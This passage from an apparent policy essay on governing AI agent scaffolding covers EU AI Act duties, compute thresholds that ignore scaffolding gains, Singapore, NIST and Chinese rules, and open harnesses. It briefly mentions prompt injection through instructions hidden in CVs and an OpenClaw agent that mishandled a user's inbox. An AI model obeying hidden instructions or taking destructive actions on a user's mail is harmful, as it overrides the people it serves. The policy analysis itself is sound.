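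Open models may still trail closed ones on harder work. In Scale Labs' test, GLM 5 scored 20.5 in mini-SWE-agent and GPT-5.5 scored 45.4 in Codex, though GLM 5 is older than the GLM 5.3 on Vals AI's list. Access terms therefore have the most force for the most capable models, where a failure could also do the most harm. They lose that force once someone releases an open model of similar ability.

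Others can still control the agent's surroundings. A company that rents out processors can close the account of a customer who uses them for attacks. A bank can demand confirmation, and a mail provider can block an account that sends thousands of messages. The deployer can limit the agent's permissions, and the law can bind the deployer if someone can identify them.

### How the law divides the duties

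The EU AI Act gives separate duties to the provider of a model, the provider of an AI system (the finished product with the model inside) and the deployer. Take an agent that ranks job applicants, which is a high-risk use:

| Party | Role under the Act | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Provider of a general-purpose model | Give builders the information they need; assess and reduce systemic risks if the model is in the top class |
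| Seller of the finished agent | Provider of the system | Show before sale that the whole system meets the Act's requirements |
| Author of a planner or connector inside it | Supplier of a component | Agree in writing to give the provider the necessary information and technical access |
| Employer | Deployer | Follow the instructions, assign competent people to oversee the agent, and monitor it |

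An author who publishes a component under a free and open-source licence does not need the written agreement. The seller of the finished agent must still meet its own duties, so it must itself check an open planner that someone else wrote.

Under Article 25 of the EU AI Act, a deployer becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or puts an ordinary system to a high-risk use. Suppose a company buys an AI office assistant to draft replies, then connects it to the recruitment mailbox and tells it to rank applicants. The company has probably become the provider of a high-risk system, even though it wrote no code and trained no model.

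### Compute thresholds and scaffolding

A company that modifies a general-purpose model can also become the provider of the modified model. Under the indicative test in the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. For an original trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵ operations. If the company cannot find out the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead. For the top class of models, whose threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a third is about 3.3 × 10²⁴.

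California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework.

Writing a planner or connecting a mailbox uses no training compute, so scaffolding adds nothing to either count. Yet the LATS scaffold, as described earlier, was worth about ten times more training compute, and Gundlach and colleagues cite a range of 10 to 100 times for some enhancements. Here is how a tenfold gain would look next to California's line:

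| Agent | Training compute, in operations | Performs like a bare model trained with | Above 10²⁶ in law? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A alone | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁵ | No |
| Model A in the scaffold | 2 × 10²⁵ | 2 × 10²⁶ | No |
| Model B alone | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | 1.2 × 10²⁶ | Yes |

Model A in its scaffold performs better than Model B alone, but only B was trained with enough compute to fall under the law. A was trained with 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so a scaffolding gain equivalent to a fivefold increase in training compute would bring it to the 10²⁶ threshold. With a hundredfold gain, a model trained with only 10²⁴ operations would reach the threshold.

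The EU rule also leaves out scaffolding. Someone who fine-tuned the 3 × 10²⁵ model with a little over 10²⁵ operations would become the provider of a modified version. Building the tenfold scaffold would improve the model as much as another 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations of training, but would count as zero operations under the rule.

The example overstates the problem in one respect, because Model B can use the same scaffold and would then probably be ahead again. A compute threshold can still identify the models with the most potential, but it does not show what a particular agent can do. The gains from scaffolding were measured on older models and vary with the task, so a regulator could not account for them simply by multiplying a model's compute by ten.

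The EU has a partial remedy, because the Commission may put a model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations in the top class on other grounds listed in the Act, including the model's level of autonomy and the tools it can access. But the extra duties would still fall on the model's provider, who may have had nothing to do with the scaffold.

### The EU's duties on the finished system

The system rules deal with scaffolding more directly because they apply regardless of compute. Besides the logging and oversight duties described earlier, the provider of a high-risk system has to manage its risks throughout its life, keep technical documentation and write instructions for deployers. The provider also has to make the system accurate and robust enough for its purpose, and secure against outsiders who try to alter its behaviour. For an agent that reads applicants' CVs, that security should include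 defences against instructions hidden in a CV.

A provider also has to reassess a system after a substantial modification. The Act defines this as a change that the original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. A new planner that lets the agent reject applicants without review could meet this definition even if the model is not retrained. The definition is close to the test proposed earlier for company reviews.

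These duties are limited mainly by which systems they cover. Few apply to an assistant that only drafts replies, although its provider must generally ensure that people know they are dealing with an AI. The Act mostly exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, do something the Act bans or fall under its transparency rules. An employer who uses an open-source general agent to rank job applicants may therefore have many duties, even though the volunteer who published it has few.

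The EU's new product liability directive treats software as a product, so people can claim compensation for certain kinds of damage from a defective agent. It applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds such software into its own product can be liable for its defects. Anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original maker's control can also take on the maker's liability. Commercial sellers therefore have a reason to test open-source scaffolding before shipping it, even when the AI Act requires little of them.

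### Singapore, the United States and China

The most direct guidance on scaffolding is Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, which the Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026 for organisations that build or buy agents. Under the framework, organisations should assess and limit risks in advance, make people meaningfully accountable, put technical controls in place and help users act responsibly. In practice, this means restricting an agent's tools and permissions, deciding when a person must approve its actions, and testing and monitoring it as it goes into use. The framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally responsible for what their agents do.

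The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on the technical standards that such controls would need. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026 to support industry standards, open protocols and research on security and identity. NIST has also asked for comments on how organisations should identify agents and decide what each may access. An agreed method would help websites, because most agents now offer no reliable identification. NIST's standards are not binding by themselves, but a customer can write them into a contract.

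China mainly regulates services that companies offer to the public. Its 2023 measures on generative AI make providers responsible for the content their services generate, and require a security assessment and a filing with the authorities if a service could influence public opinion. They do not cover tools that an organisation develops and uses without offering them to the public, such as an internal office assistant. Separate rules that took effect on July 15, 2026 cover services that imitate a human personality and interact emotionally with users, so they apply more to companion apps than to coding agents.

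| Jurisdiction | Legal force | Whom it mainly addresses | How it treats scaffolding |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Binding, with high-risk duties still to come | Providers and deployers | As part of the finished system |
| Singapore | Voluntary | Organisations that build or deploy agents | Directly, through tools, permissions and approvals |
| United States (NIST) | Voluntary | Industry and standards bodies | Through technical standards for identity and security |
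| China | Binding | Providers of public services | Indirectly, through the service |

Singapore's approach seems the most useful for a company that has to configure an agent now, because it deals with choices the company makes. It would do little about a careless company. The EU can punish a careless company, but only if the agent falls into a regulated category. Neither can do much about an anonymous person who runs a forked harness with an open-weight model, except through the services that person's agent contacts.

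### The case for open scaffolding

If developers responded to these difficulties by withholding general-purpose loops, they would achieve very little. Any competent programmer can rewrite 100 lines of Python, so withholding them would barely hinder an attacker, while other people would lose a good deal.

Researchers benefit most clearly from open harnesses. Vals AI chose a minimal open harness so that differences in scores would come from the models, and other groups can use it to rerun the tests. An open harness also lets outsiders read the code that grants permissions. With a closed one, they have to rely on its documentation or infer the rules from the agent's behaviour.

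The arguments about competition are more evenly balanced. Nine of the 30 agents in the Index let users choose among model providers, so customers can switch when prices or terms change. Gundlach and colleagues think good scaffolds could help cheap models compete with expensive ones. They think greater concentration is more likely, partly because outside harness builders, unlike a model's developer, cannot train the model to suit their harness. They compare this to Apple's power to favour its own apps in its store. They offer this as speculation, but the cutoffs of 2025 and 2026 show that depending on one supplier is risky. Open harnesses that work with several models reduce that risk.

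Openness has security risks as well as benefits. Both defenders and attackers can find flaws in public code, and a fix for OpenClaw may never reach many of its 47,700 forks. Publication alone also doesn't make a harness safe, since OpenClaw's code was already public when Yue's agent mishandled her inbox.

Scaffolding that contains expert methods for breaking into networks deserves more caution, because it would be much harder to reproduce than a simple loop and might improve every model that ran in it. Before publishing it, its developers could share it with people who defend networks and test how much it improves several open-weight models. OpenAI's experience with GPT-2 suggests that this would delay wider access by months at best, but defenders could use that time to fix flaws.

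For everything else, the most practical condition is a safe default. Developers of an open project cannot control what people do with their copies, but they do choose the settings each copy starts with. If OpenClaw requires confirmation before deleting email and passes stop commands straight to the harness, a fork will do the same until its owner changes the code.
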